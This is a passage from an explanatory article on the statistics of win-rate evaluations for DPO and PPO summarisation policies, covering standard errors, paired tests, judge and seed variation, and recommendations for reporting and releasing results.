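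The change of test also widened DPO's lead over PPO, from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these leads imply that DPO would beat PPO in 54% of direct comparisons on Reddit and 62% on news. DPO may perform better on unfamiliar text, or it may write longer news summaries than PPO.

### How many posts a comparison needs

Even if two teams used the same test, their results would vary with the posts they happened to draw. For a win rate p measured on n posts, the standard error is

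standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A win rate of 61% on 250 posts has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 250), or about 3.1 percentage points. The true win rate could easily be two standard errors away in either direction, anywhere from 55% to 67%.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that its new penalty won 60.8% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, ±2.9 points, over five draws of 50 posts. The ±2.9 is almost certainly the standard error of the average, though the paper doesn't say so. It is close to the 3.1 points expected for all 250 comparisons, whereas the results of the individual draws would typically vary by about 6.9 points.

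The new penalty's win rate against ordinary PPO is 3.5 standard errors above 50%, so its lead is very unlikely to be chance. Its lead over the next best alternative, a penalty based on the χ² divergence, is much less certain. The new penalty won 92.4% of comparisons against the SFT model and the χ² penalty won 90.4%, a gap of 2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. With the larger Gemma-7B, the new penalty beat ordinary PPO on 53.2% of posts. If that test also had 250 comparisons, the result is only one standard error above 50%.

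A gap between two win rates is less certain than either win rate, because both vary. If each method is tested on its own random sample of n posts, the standard error of the gap between 61% and 57% is

√((0.61 × 0.39 + 0.57 × 0.43) / n) = √(0.483 / n)

By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a 4-point gap, this requires

n = 0.483 × (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 1,160 posts per method

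If the true gap is exactly 4 points, a test of this size will still miss it about half the time, whenever the measured gap is smaller than that. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 2,370 posts per method.

Researchers can usually manage with fewer by testing both methods on the same posts. Some author references are easy to beat and others are hard, so two policies tend to win and lose on the same ones. Those posts add nothing to the difference between the policies and no longer add noise to it. Suppose that a test on 1,000 posts had these invented results:

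| | PPO beats the author | PPO loses to the author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO beats the author | 440 | 170 | 610 |
| DPO loses to the author | 130 | 260 | 390 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

DPO won 61% and PPO 57%, but the gap depends only on the 300 posts where their results differ. Let b be the share of posts on which only DPO beat the author, and c the share on which only PPO did. Then

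gap = b − c = 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.04

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = √((0.30 − 0.0016) / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

The gap is therefore 2.3 standard errors and counts as significant. With the same totals but separate samples of 1,000 posts, it would be only 1.8 standard errors and would not. How many posts a paired test needs depends on how often the two results differ:

| Posts on which the two results differ | Posts needed for a 4-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors |
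|---|---|
| 48% (as if the results were unrelated) | about 1,160 |
| 30% | about 720 |
| 20% | about 480 |

If the judge can declare ties, a policy gets half a point for each one. The researchers subtract one policy's points from the other's on each post, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of posts to get the standard error.

None of this is possible with the two win rates alone. A proper test of 61% against 57% also requires knowing which posts each policy won.

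Comparing DPO's summaries directly with PPO's takes even fewer judgments. Each post needs one judgment instead of two, and with about 600 posts, the expected result of 54% for DPO is 1.96 standard errors above 50%.

There are enough Reddit posts for all of these tests. Stiennon and colleagues' selection leaves about 4,500 posts for final evaluations, which gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points at a win rate of 61%.

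Judging more posts does not reduce errors from other sources, such as random variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained a 1B model four times, changing only the random seed, and two of the runs failed badly. If win rates had a standard deviation of just 2 points across training runs, the gap between single runs of two methods would have a standard error of 2.8 points, however many posts were judged. Banerjee and colleagues trained each model twice and plotted the range, which at least shows whether the two runs agree.

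The choice of judge is another source of error, and a large test does not remove it. With 2,048 posts, Banerjee and colleagues' win rates have a sampling error of only about 1 point. But when they had a second language model repeat the summary comparisons for five of their models, its verdict differed from the first judge's in 34% of the comparisons. These disagreements may cancel out, as they largely did in the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with people, but the sampling error does not show whether they do.

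### What to report and release

Most of these problems are easy to avoid if a paper states how the researchers ran the test and they publish its raw results. A report of a win rate should include the following:

- The opponent, with the exact text of its summaries. DPO's 61% and 36% come from the same policy, and a 92.4% win rate over an SFT model is not evidence about Reddit authors.
- The judge's exact version and the full prompt. "GPT-4" alone is not enough. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with published weights, partly because no company could update them during the study. Other teams can also run the same judge years later.
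- The temperature, the length limit and the average length of both sides' summaries. The limit should name the tokenizer, since 48, 50 and 53 tokens can be closer than they look or in a different order.
- The number of posts, how the researchers chose them and how they counted ties. Without the number of posts, nobody can tell whether a gap like the one between 61% and 57% is larger than chance would produce. The posts should also be different from those used to choose training settings.
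- The number of training runs, and whether the win rate is an average or the best result. The figure of nearly 80% is for the best of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B models, and an average would probably be lower.
- The SFT model's score against the same opponent. The SFT scores of 42.3% and 48.5% are a warning that two seemingly identical tests may not be.
- Gains in percentage points. An increase from 42.3% to 81.6% is 39.3 points, and nobody would mistake that for a win rate of 92.9%.

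The most useful release is a file with every post's identifier, both summaries and the judge's verdict. Other researchers can use it to run a paired test, correct for length or repeat the comparisons with a new judge. With 1,000 posts and about 50 tokens per summary, the file is small, and producing it takes no extra computation.

Researchers should also evaluate at least one publicly available policy in the same way and report its score, as Huang and colleagues did with OpenAI's released 1.3B policy. The same judge scored both that policy and their own against the same references, so this comparison is far more informative than setting their win rate of nearly 80% against OpenAI's published 61%.

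A shared policy also allows an approximate conversion between tests. Suppose that it scored 61% in an older test and scores 70% in a new one, where a new method scores 80%. The shared policy's odds rose from 1.56 to 2.33, a factor of 1.49. Dividing the new method's odds by the same factor gives its expected result in the older test:

(0.80 / 0.20) / 1.49 = 2.68, a win rate of about 73%

The new method therefore leads the shared policy by an estimated 12 points on the older scale, not by the 19 points between 80% and 61%. All three measured win rates have sampling errors, and with 1,000 separate posts for each, the standard error of the converted figure is about 2.4 points.

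The conversion assumes that the new test raises every policy's odds of winning by the same factor. Checking this requires at least two policies included in both tests, preferably an SFT model and a preference-trained policy. A judge that strongly prefers long summaries, for instance, would probably raise the preference-trained policy's odds more. If the two factors are similar, the conversion is reasonable for policies of the same general kind. If they differ a lot, researchers should have one judge compare the saved summaries from both tests again.

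Huang and colleagues have already published suitable SFT models, reward models and PPO policies in three sizes with four seeds each, 36 in all. A team could use a 6.9B SFT model and the PPO policy trained from it, and report the seed so that others can use the same pair. The 1B policies are a poor choice because two of the four runs failed. Once someone has published the pair's summaries of a fixed set of test posts, other teams only need to pay for the judge.
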